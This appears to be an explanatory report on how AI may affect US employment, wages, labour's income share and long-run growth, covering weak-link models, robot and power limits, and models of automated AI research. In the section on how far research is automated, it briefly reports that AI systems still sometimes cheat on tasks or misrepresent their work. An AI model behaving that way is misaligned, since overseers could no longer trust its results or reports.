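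Comparing employment with its earlier trend does not isolate the effect of AI, and the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap. Over-hiring fits the fall since April 2023 better than the full gap of 1.5 million jobs, because correcting a hiring surge should return employment to its old trend, not take it far below. But the old trend may now be too high, because retirements and tighter immigration are shrinking the workforce. If white-collar employment would otherwise have stayed flat after April 2023, only 700,000 jobs are missing. However, a shortage of workers cannot easily explain why other jobs kept growing.

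Chalfant reports in *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* that Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation back RAISE US. Its donors have an interest in how the public sees AI's effect on jobs, but the estimate is simple enough for others to check against public employment data.

The researchers say that firms are not hiring these workers in the first place, rather than laying them off, which matches the ADP data. Employers do attribute some layoffs to AI. Business Today's *US jobs paradox* counts 116,175 in the first eight months of 2026, about 22% of all announced cuts. That is less than 0.1% of the labour force, and a company may name AI when it has several reasons for cutting jobs. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) instead track actual claims for unemployment benefits in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the Hyman group has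 suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among Californian graduates in exposed jobs.

A surge of Chinese imports eliminated about 1.5 to 2 million US jobs between 2000 and 2007, according to estimates in Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026). If AI caused all of the shortfall, its effect on jobs would already be about as large as that shock, which devastated many manufacturing towns, though it would still equal about 1% of the labour force.

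### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for early job losses because chatbots can already answer many customers' questions. In the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a substantial fall in the employment of young workers in occupations including customer support.

Chatbots may not have caused the fall in customer support, because American companies also move call centres abroad. Exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, have also declined, so offshoring probably doesn't fully explain the decline across exposed jobs. But the tests for interest rates and over-hiring treat exposed jobs as a group, so they cannot show what caused the fall in customer support.

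The Philippines is the main counter-example. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports that overseas call-centre employment is still growing quickly. Jobs in the Philippine industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to about 2 million. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so the increase is weak evidence of how chatbots have affected hiring. But companies are still hiring abroad, so chatbots have not yet removed the need for people in this work.

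### Pay

If AI is reducing demand for some workers, their pay could fall even where they keep their jobs. In the ADP records, base salaries have grown at similar rates in more and less exposed jobs, though these figures leave out bonuses and shares. Business Today reports that the job site Indeed compared job titles with their own past pay and found that advertised pay for exposed jobs has risen 4.7% relative to other jobs since ChatGPT's release. The rise shrinks to 2.4% after adjusting for seniority, so part of it reflects employers looking for more experienced people.

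Apollo's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. After 2023, inflation-adjusted pay growth in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by 6.7 percentage points relative to less exposed ones, with no detectable effect on employment. This comparison removes the influence of interest rates or immigration only if they affect both groups equally. Only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed, and the economist Ben Zipperer considers that sample too small to establish a convincing link, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers' Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026). Acemoglu also sees no convincing evidence of wage effects yet, though he expects AI to eventually affect wages more than employment.

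### Labour's share of income

The US labour share has fallen to a record low. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

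The labour share began falling in the 1970s, about fifty years before generative AI. It had peaked at about 58% in 1970, and it fell faster in the 2000s. Economists point to cheaper computers, which let companies produce more with fewer workers, and to imports, which replaced some American production. They also point to a few very productive companies that spend relatively little on labour and took a larger part of the market, and to unions' loss of members and bargaining power.

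The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a slightly different measure, which covers only nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own labour. The figures below come from CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* and Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

| Date | Labour share, nonfarm businesses |
|---|---|
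| Late 1940s | about 65% |
| Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| Early 2020 | 57.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

The labour share fell by 6 percentage points in the 20 years to 2020 and by another 5 in the just over six years since. If it kept falling at the recent pace, it would still be about 45% in 2036, whereas it approaches zero in Restrepo's model of full automation.

AI may have contributed to the recent acceleration in the labour share's decline, but nobody has measured by how much. Corporate profits before tax have risen to 13.2% of domestic income, from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. Some of those profits go to companies such as Nvidia that sell equipment for AI, and they would lower the labour share even if AI had not replaced a single worker. Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026) lists corporate consolidation and tariff-related price rises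 as other possible causes.

Workers can become better off in absolute terms even as their share of income falls. Since the end of 2000, output per hour has risen by 66% and inflation-adjusted hourly compensation by 25%, though part of the difference comes from using different inflation measures. Many workers have also gained from rising share prices through their retirement accounts. Investment gains like these could eventually make work optional if enough people owned enough shares.

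### Telling job loss from optional work

When firms hire fewer people and nothing replaces the lost wages, that is job loss, however productive the machines are. A graduate who earns 13% less because firms in her field are hiring less has fewer choices. If work were becoming optional, labour force participation would fall while the incomes of people who do not work held steady or rose.

| Sign | Job loss | Optional work | United States, late 2026 |
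|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Falls | Falls | 61.8%, down 0.1 points in November |
| Income of people without jobs | Falls | Holds steady or rises | Not in the monthly jobs report |
| People outside the labour force who want a job | Increase | Decrease | 5.5 million, down 547,000 in November |
| Why fewer people work | Firms stop hiring or lay people off | People quit or never apply | Weak hiring, retirement, less immigration |
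| Pay for jobs people dislike | Stagnates | Rises quickly | Average hourly pay up 3%, less than inflation |

Only the third row leans towards optional work, and one month's change is weak evidence. About 105 million American adults are outside the labour force, and only about 5% of them say they want a job. Most of the rest are retired, studying, ill or caring for someone, so it is normal for a low share to want work, and this may have nothing to do with AI.

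Ageing could also produce a false positive. If more people retire on pensions and shares that have risen in value, participation falls and the average income of people without jobs rises, even if machines have replaced nobody. A better test would follow people aged 25 to 54, exclude a working partner's wages, and use median income, because a few wealthy shareholders can raise the average. Suppose participation in that age group fell from 80% to 70%. If the typical person who left went from $60,000 a year in wages to $20,000 in benefits, that would be job loss. If they received $60,000 in dividends or government cheques and told surveys that they did not want a job, work would have become optional for them.

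## Why might growth stay gradual even if AI becomes very capable?

US productivity and labour figures show no break from past trends so far, perhaps because AI is not yet good enough or because firms are still learning to use it. But even very capable AI might speed up growth only slowly, because an economy gains little from doing some things extremely well if it does others no better than before.

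Weak links are tasks that hold back the rest. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals brittle. Better onboard computers would not have saved it. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer to build a model of economic development on the same principle in 1993.

### How weak links limit output

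The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, tasks combine like car parts, and a factory with extra wheels but no extra engines builds no extra cars. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other. Weak-link models set σ below 1, so a shortage of any essential task limits total output.

Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited while everything else stays the same. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by:

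(1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to 1/(1 − s), the same formula that applies to a job done in stages. Suppose a firm needs 50 hours to build a machine, including one hour of programming. If AI makes the programming instant, the machine takes 49 hours and the firm can build about 2% more machines. If AI removes 25 of the 50 hours, output doubles, and if it removes 45, output rises tenfold.

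The table shows output as a multiple of today's for different values of s and σ.

| Share of GDP that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly all software) | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. At σ = 0.3 (σ measures how easily some tasks can substitute for others), automating half the economy at no cost raises output by about a third, which is less than 20 years of ordinary growth would add. The choice of σ matters just as much. Depending on σ, the gain from automating 90% of the economy ranges from 80% to a thousandfold.

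The formula also leaves out what happens to displaced workers. Suppose people do all the work, σ is 0.5, and machines then take over 90% of the tasks. Output rises tenfold if the displaced workers stay at home. If they all move into the remaining tasks and do them equally well, each of those tasks has ten times as many workers and output rises a hundredfold. Weak links therefore hold growth back most when people cannot easily change jobs, or when there are too few tools and buildings for them to use in their new jobs.

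### Where past growth came from

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate how much weak links have mattered in the past. In their model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3, which means the tasks are hard to substitute for one another.

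Switching a task from a person to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as machines keep getting better. Suppose a worker and a machine each cost $20 to do an hour's worth of a task, and the machine improves 3.6% a year faster than the worker. Ten years later, the machine does the same work for about 30% less than the worker would.

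This gives a simple equation for TFP growth:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus productivity growth from any other source. For American private business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti estimate it at −0.1% a year at most. Machines improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people, and capital's share of income averaged 35%. The equation gives productivity growth of −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, which matches the official figure. Such a low baseline is plausible because official figures already adjust for education. Without a computer, today's graduates are probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than graduates were in 1950.

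Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much slower growth would have been if firms had stopped automating new tasks in some past year, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did.

| Sector | TFP growth per year | Machines' lead over people, points a year (at least) | Share of TFP growth lost without new automation (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
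| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail, from 1987 | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

Most growth in private business came from using machines for more and more tasks, which removed weak links one after another, so better machines were not enough by themselves.

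These estimates depend heavily on how fast automation spread, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By that measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If tasks were automated at half that rate, the machines' lead over people in private business could be as small as 0.1 points a year.

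Some evidence on σ comes from the share of business income paid for computers. Jones and Tonetti point out that this share rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. But these figures come from data published in 2024, before much of the recent spending on AI, and the rising rent for Nvidia's H100 chips suggests that demand for computing may now be stronger.

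### Two paths for the future

Jones and Tonetti run the model forward, adding a feedback in which automation speeds up research. At one extreme, AI continues the historical pattern of automation in private business. At the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Jones calls the fast case "Moore's Law everywhere" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), slides for a talk in May. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

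Both simulations start in 2020. The table gives growth in income per person and compares 2040 income with what it would be if growth had stayed at 2%.

| Simulation | Growth at the start | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2040 | Income in 2040 compared with the 2% trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History continues (March 2026) | 2.0% | Just over 2% | Just over 2% | 1.03 times |
| Fast case (March 2026) | 4.2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | 2.4 times |
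| Fast case (May 2026) | 4.7% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 3.2 times |

In the slow case, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above the trend. In the fast case, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task. That is impossible in a real economy and only means that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year.

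Jones and Tonetti are still revising their figures. In January, they put income in 2060 at 19% above trend in the slow case, compared with 13% in March. The fast case sped up between March and May.

Even the fast case falls short of Musk's claims about robots, which require output to at least triple by 2036. By the May figures, income per person would slightly more than double between 2026 and 2036. But the economy has not followed that path, which requires growth of about 6% by now. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since 2019. If the fast case started today, income per person in 2036 would be about 1.8 times its present level, and growth would reach 13% in 2046.

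Jones's slides predict that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. According to survival8's *AI And Our Economic Future* (2026), an unofficial write-up of one of his talks, he considers the fast case too aggressive and the slow one probably not aggressive enough.

### What earlier technologies did to growth

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a roughly twentyfold increase. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet all spread during that time, and none of them changed the long-run rate. As Conversable Economist recounts, Jones suggests that the economy may have needed these inventions just to keep growing at 2%. Each technology eventually runs out of easy improvements, so growth would have slowed without the next one. AI could be the latest of these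 inventions, and keep growth near 2% rather than raise it.

Growth might stay gradual partly because reorganising around a new technology is slow, as the J-curve describes. A steam-powered factory drove its machines from one central shaft. Electric motors let owners put each machine wherever it was most useful, but only after they had rearranged the factory. Driverless cars have been slow to spread too, and are still uncommon more than 20 years after a Stanford team won a 2005 race for them organised by the US defence department's research agency.

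AI may spread faster than electric motors did because much of it is software, which a firm can start using without rebuilding anything. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040* says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected obstacles have not appeared so far. Most businesses in Ramp's data already pay for AI, but few firms report large gains. This suggests that most have yet to reorganize their work around AI, as factories had to rearrange their layouts to benefit fully from electric motors.

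The 150-year record of steady growth is also weaker evidence than it might seem. The technologies of that period all automated some tasks and left the rest to people as weak links, so the record cannot show what would happen if a technology removed every weak link.

### Physical work

Many of the remaining weak links are physical. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and Marinescu, the economist who doubts Musk's timeline, divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. People can do the intelligence sector's work remotely, while the physical sector's work requires a person or a machine on site. Their physical sector includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as lifting boxes.

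In Körding and Marinescu's model, output needs both intellectual and physical work, and neither can fully replace the other. As AI improves, each extra unit of intelligence adds less, and output approaches a ceiling set by the amount of physical work. Their shorter article, *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, compares this to a baseball player whose brain becomes infinitely clever but who still cannot hit a ball that is out of reach.

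Saturation rules out infinite growth, but the ceiling on output could still be quite high. Kording and Marinescu set σ between the two sectors at 0.6, based on how easily American manufacturers swap workers for machines, and they count about 30% of US workers as physical. If the physical sector also earned about 30% of income, unlimited intelligence would raise output about sixfold under the weak-link formula. That is about as much as ten years of growth at 20%, the top of Amodei's range. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, output would rise by only about two-thirds.

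Kording and Marinescu give three pieces of evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. Research productivity falls by 8 to 10% a year, so the economy needs ever more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. Information technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. And a study of gifted children rejected two future Nobel Prize winners because their IQ scores were too low. This last example is weak, because differences between clever people reveal little about what billions of AI workers could do.

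Their simulations also show how physical limits could affect wages. When AI takes over some office work, cheap intelligence makes the remaining human work more valuable, so wages rise. Later, so many people move into physical jobs that there is not enough equipment to go around, and wages fall. If AI capacity doubles every six months, however, wages rise throughout automation and then level off. More physical equipment would help wages in either case, so the supply of machines matters for pay as well as growth.

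### How quickly robots, chips and power could grow

Robots could remove the physical limit, but they have improved more slowly than software. Kording and Marinescu cite 2021 figures that put the average price of an industrial robot, after inflation, at over $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025. That is a fall of roughly 5% a year, though the last few years are forecasts. The price of using AI for a given task halves about every six months.

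Prices are a poor guide to how many robots there could be. Musk expects more than a billion humanoid robots within ten years. In a hypothetical scenario, annual shipments double every year from 2026 to 2036, and each robot works 7,000 hours a year (20 hours a day for 350 days) and does as much per hour as a person. For comparison, the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers do about 7 trillion hours a year, at about 2,000 hours each. The scenario's starting figures are assumptions.

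| Robots shipped in 2026 | Shipped in 2036 | Total built by the end of 2036 | Human hours they could replace each year | Share of the world's working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20 million | 41 million | 0.3 trillion | 4% |
| 50,000 | 51 million | 102 million | 0.7 trillion | 10% |
| 500,000 | 512 million | 1 billion | 7.2 trillion | 100% |

Yearly doubling therefore reaches Musk's billion only if manufacturers start from about half a million robots in 2026. If they start from 50,000, they would have to multiply shipments by about 2.6 every year. The middle row would still mean a large change, since 102 million robots could do more than twice the hours Americans now work. If each robot worked at half a person's speed, the figures in the last two columns would halve. Musk expects each robot to be at least five times as productive as a person, which would raise the figures.

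Doubling output every year for ten years would also be hard to organise. Körding and Marinescu report that manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average to complete. Output that doubled every year would more than quadruple in that time, so a company would have to start building factories for over four times its current output. Its suppliers of motors, batteries and sensors would have to do the same.

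Demand would have to justify the expense. At $20,000 each, about the price of an industrial robot, the 512 million robots shipped in 2036 (last row) would cost about $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of what the world now produces in a year. Buyers would pay that if each robot did the work of several people, but there would have to be evidence of this years earlier, when companies were deciding whether to build the factories.

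The robots would need electricity as well. If each used 500 watts on average, 102 million would need about 50 gigawatts, the output of around 50 large nuclear reactors. A billion would need about 500 gigawatts, roughly as much as the United States uses now. Power stations and grid connections take years to build, so suppliers would have to commit to them before the robots existed.

Electricity supply sets a similar limit on the use of computer chips. If growth matched the midpoints of the ranges Musk gave the G20 meeting, chip production would be about 41 times its present level in ten years, while electricity generation outside China would be about four times its present level. Either each chip would have to use about a tenth as much power, or AI would have to take a much larger share of the electricity supply. Electricity generation in rich countries has grown far more slowly than Musk's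 figure. At 3% a year, it would rise by only about a third in a decade.

But the energy limit may ease. Kording and Marinescu cite research finding that the energy efficiency of computing improved about a hundredfold per decade. Even a tenth of that improvement would be enough to keep pace with Musk's growth rates. A power shortage could therefore delay AI's effects by a few years without stopping them. Every extra robot, though, would still need a factory, materials and electricity.

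### How the weak links could give way

Critics of the gradual view mostly accept that weak links exist but dispute how long people will be needed for them. The blog Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical labour around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. It argues that once machines do all the tasks that growth requires, σ hardly matters, because the remaining limits are things like energy rather than human labour. This is consistent with the formula, in which output grows without limit as s approaches 100%, for any positive σ.

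Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor replies that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. Robots could rewire buildings and make more robots even if parents still wanted a human kindergarten teacher, though Baumol's cost disease could then make such teaching relatively more expensive.

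This argument depends mostly on the forecast of human-level robots by 2030. According to the forecast, robots' hardware is an ordinary engineering problem and their software is close to good enough. If that is right, the slow automation in Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, is out of date. But even if robots match people in 2030, they will still have to reach millions of workplaces, and judging by the table, this could take much of the following decade.

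In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model raise productivity across all tasks, while in practice the most expensive bottlenecks would attract the most research. He also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate kind of labour that can grow quickly. Both changes would speed up growth. But inventors have always had a reason to replace expensive labour, and the historical estimates already include the results, so Coey's point depends on AI making that research much more effective than before.

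The σ of 0.3 used in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* may also be too low. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that other models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 to 0.67, and that one allows values up to 0.83. Making half the economy free would raise output by about a third if σ is 0.3, but would roughly quadruple it if σ is 0.67. Nobody has measured σ for an economy with very capable AI. Economists infer it from how firms swapped workers for machines in the past, when machines could not do most of the tasks people did.

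AI could also make tasks easier to substitute by changing how people organise them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that the gains from automation depend on both how many tasks AI can do and how the tasks are arranged in a workflow. Suppose a report takes six steps and AI can do three of them. If those steps alternate with human ones, people have to hand work over and check it each time. If the firm puts the three steps together, AI can do them in a single run. A redesign can also remove a task, as online shops removed the till. Weak-link models with a fixed list of tasks leave out this kind of reorganisation, though Jones and Tonetti allow firms to find new ways of doing each task.

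Weak links may delay full automation without preventing it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines take over more and more tasks, even when those tasks are hard to substitute, until capital does all the production. Of Jones and Tonetti's three long-run outcomes, only the one in which people must always do some tasks ends with slow growth. But even if machines eventually do everything, the 2036 prediction requires them to remove nearly all the weak links within ten years, including physical ones that depend on factories and power stations that companies have yet to build.

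## What could make growth accelerate abruptly?

In the gradual models, people keep doing some of the essential work for decades. Growth could be very different if AI took over the research that improves AI, because each advance would help produce the next. Economists who model this often say it leads to a discontinuity or a singularity, but they and others use these words for quite different kinds of change.

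### Four kinds of abrupt change

AI could cause a one-time jump in output. If it doubled the speed of every accountant and then stopped improving, the economy would be larger but would return to its old growth rate. A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate. In explosive growth, the growth rate keeps rising, and there may be no break in any particular year, even if the path looks like one in hindsight. An economy may also switch to a new growth rate after it crosses a threshold, such as the point when machines can do every task.

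| Kind of change | Example | Output after 20 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Growth stays at 2% | 1.5 |
| One-time jump | Output jumps by 10% once, and growth stays at 2% | 1.6 |
| Trend break | Growth rises from 2% to 4% after five years | 2.0 |
| Explosive growth | Growth starts at 2% and rises by a tenth of itself every year | 3.0 |
| Threshold switch | Growth goes from 2% to 18% when machines can do everything, after five years | 13 |

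*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly distinguishes a "slow takeoff" in AI capabilities, which is continuous progress that outsiders can observe, from a "fast takeoff", which is a series of jumps that outsiders cannot keep up with. A slow takeoff can be faster than exponential, so someone who expects no sudden jumps in AI may still expect explosive growth.

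### The condition for research that speeds itself up

Most models of AI improving itself begin with an equation for the growth of technology. If A is the level of technology and S is the amount of research effort, then:

growth rate of A = S^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they are only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of technology halves the rate at which the same researchers can improve it.

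Now suppose AI does all the research, and A measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so S is proportional to A. Replacing S with A gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with every improvement, without limit. If λ is smaller than β, growth fades because ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of AI researchers expands. If the two are equal, the growth rate is constant.

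The same condition can be stated in terms of doublings. When research effort doubles, technology doubles λ/β times. This ratio is usually written r, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains why with an example. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output becomes new input. Input then grows by 2 units, or 1%. When input reaches 400, output has to be 40 for input to keep growing at 1%. If output has doubled twice instead, to 80, input grows by 8 units, or 2%, and its next doubling takes about half as long.

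*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts numbers into the equation using estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied past progress in three areas of AI research and found r between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Better software currently halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months. The table starts from that pace and compares the paper's case with two others.

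| λ − β | Time for the ninth doubling | Time for all nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| +0.39 (Chan and colleagues) | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| 0 | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| −0.39 | 3.3 years | 12.5 years |

In the top row, AI software improves about 500-fold in 17 months. By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the calculation continued, the software would become infinitely good after about 19 months, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

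The λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, while economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. But progress still accelerates with a lower λ. If λ is lowered to 1 and β to 0.72, r stays the same and a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

The value of r is more important, and the evidence on it is weak. For two of the three research areas, the 90% range extends below 1. The data also come from years in which AI companies were rapidly buying more computing power, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, and including them would raise r. Even if r is above 1 now, it must eventually fall below 1 because computation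 has physical limits.

### How much AI research is already automated

The equation describes what happens once AI does all the research, which it does not do yet. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They also suggest, based on recent trends, that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. But they note that AI systems still sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

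Fully automating research could greatly increase research capacity. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or small chunks of text, a day. AI models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. OpenAI's computing power could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that there would be enough useful work for 20 million researchers.

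### From better AI to faster economic growth

An AI company could improve its software 500-fold without raising GDP much, if the rest of the economy could not use the improvement. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models the economy as a network of research sectors, such as software and computer hardware, connected by two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. For example, better AI software helps design better chips, which can run more AI. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research.

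Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research, even if neither is strong enough by itself. Forethought's article, which draws on mathematical work by two of the same economists, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, adds up the r of each loop. If software had an r of 0.7 and chip design 0.5, progress in either alone would fade, but together they would have an r of 1.2 and progress would accelerate.

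Davidson and colleagues then run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, assuming that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Within six years, technology and output reach a singularity, where they become infinite in the model. That would happen by the end of 2032 if those conditions held today, or by 2036, the year Musk gave, if they first held in 2030.

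The simulation assumes a time when AI will be able to do all software research rather than predicting it, and its results are only as good as the trends behind them. Davidson and colleagues find that weak links would not prevent explosive growth if machines took over new tasks quickly enough, but the six-year figure is much less secure. Chan and colleagues write that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow progress. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers, so the two are not independent evidence.

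The physical part of the loop is slower but harder to exhaust. If robots could build robots and chip factories, doubling the number of robots would double the number they could build, and any improvement in their design would push r above 1. Forethought puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% from better software, 65% from better chip designs and 80% from robots building chip factories, taking each on its own. These rough judgements leave out regulation and other ways people might slow things down.

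### What happens at full automation

Growth could also change abruptly even if research doesn't speed up. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which machines take over tasks in order of difficulty. In its "business as usual" scenario, machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, some tasks always remain, and output grows by about 2% a year. In two other scenarios, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can, arrives after 20 years or after five, and growth settles at 18% a year.

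As long as some tasks need people, each new machine adds less output than the one before, because machines become more plentiful relative to the people they work with. Once machines can do every task, each new machine adds as much as the last. The economy can then grow indefinitely by using machines to build more machines, even if technology stops improving.

The 18% follows directly from numbers that Korinek and Suh chose. Each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year, and 0.1 units wear out. Another 0.04 reflects people's impatience to consume now. They halve what is left because people prefer to spread their spending evenly over time:

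(0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.18

If each unit of capital produced 0.3 units of output instead of 0.5, growth would be 8%. By the paper's formula, 18% growth also requires the economy to invest 56% of its output, while rich countries invest roughly a fifth to a quarter. Full automation could switch the economy to much faster growth, but how fast depends on how productive the machines are and how much of their output people are willing to invest rather than consume.

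In the model, wages collapse before machines can do everything, because displaced workers crowd into the few tasks left. In the five-year scenario this happens after about three years. With the model's starting values, pay falls by almost two-thirds, to the cost of having a machine do the same work. Thompson and colleagues raised the same possibility in their response to Restrepo.

Scarce resources could also stop the growth. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that receives 10% of income, the economy eventually stops growing and wages still fall, even though some tasks always need people. So automation can put the economy on a new growth path, but that growth may not last long.

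### The argument from the distant past

Some researchers expect another acceleration because growth has accelerated before. Michael Kremer, the economist behind the weak-links model, found that the population's growth rate over the last million years was roughly proportional to its size, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). More people had more ideas, including better farming methods, which then fed more people.

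Forethought's population figures show the pattern. The world had about 200 million people in the year 0 and took 1,100 years to reach 400 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. If the growth rate had been exactly proportional to population, each doubling would have taken half as long as the one before, which is roughly what happened.

The economists Robin Hanson and David Roodman drew different conclusions from this history. In 2000 Hanson divided it into periods of steady growth based on hunting, farming and industry, each about a hundred times faster than the last. In his account, growth changes through rare trend breaks, and the next one could bring an economy that doubles in days or weeks. Hanson called the evidence for this weak, and it rests on only two past transitions. In 2020 Roodman fitted a single equation, with random shocks, to estimates of world output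 since 10,000 BC. In his model, growth accelerates smoothly, and output on the middle path of his projections became infinite in 2047. He took this as a sign that the economy's path could be unstable, not as a reliable date.

The main objection is that much of the data is guesswork. Nobody counted the world's people or its output in 5,000 BC, and many early output figures are a population estimate multiplied by a guess at what people needed to survive. Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, argued in 2020 that researchers cannot use such data to tell steady acceleration from a few separate jumps. The choice of estimate also matters a great deal for later dates. If 300 million people were alive in the year 0 instead of 200 million, population grew less than half as fast over the next 1,100 years as Forethought's figures suggest.

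The data since about 1800 are much better, and they show acceleration followed by a slowdown. For the earlier pattern to continue, world population would have to rise from 6.4 billion in 2000 to 12.8 billion well before 2040, but it is only a little over 8 billion now. As families got richer, they chose to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to a matching increase in people with ideas. AI could restore the link, because companies can spend extra output on chips that run more AI researchers. This is the best reason to think the distant past is relevant, and it depends on the same condition on r as before. The old data add little to the estimates from AI research.

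### Why the feedback might be weaker

#### Too many researchers at once

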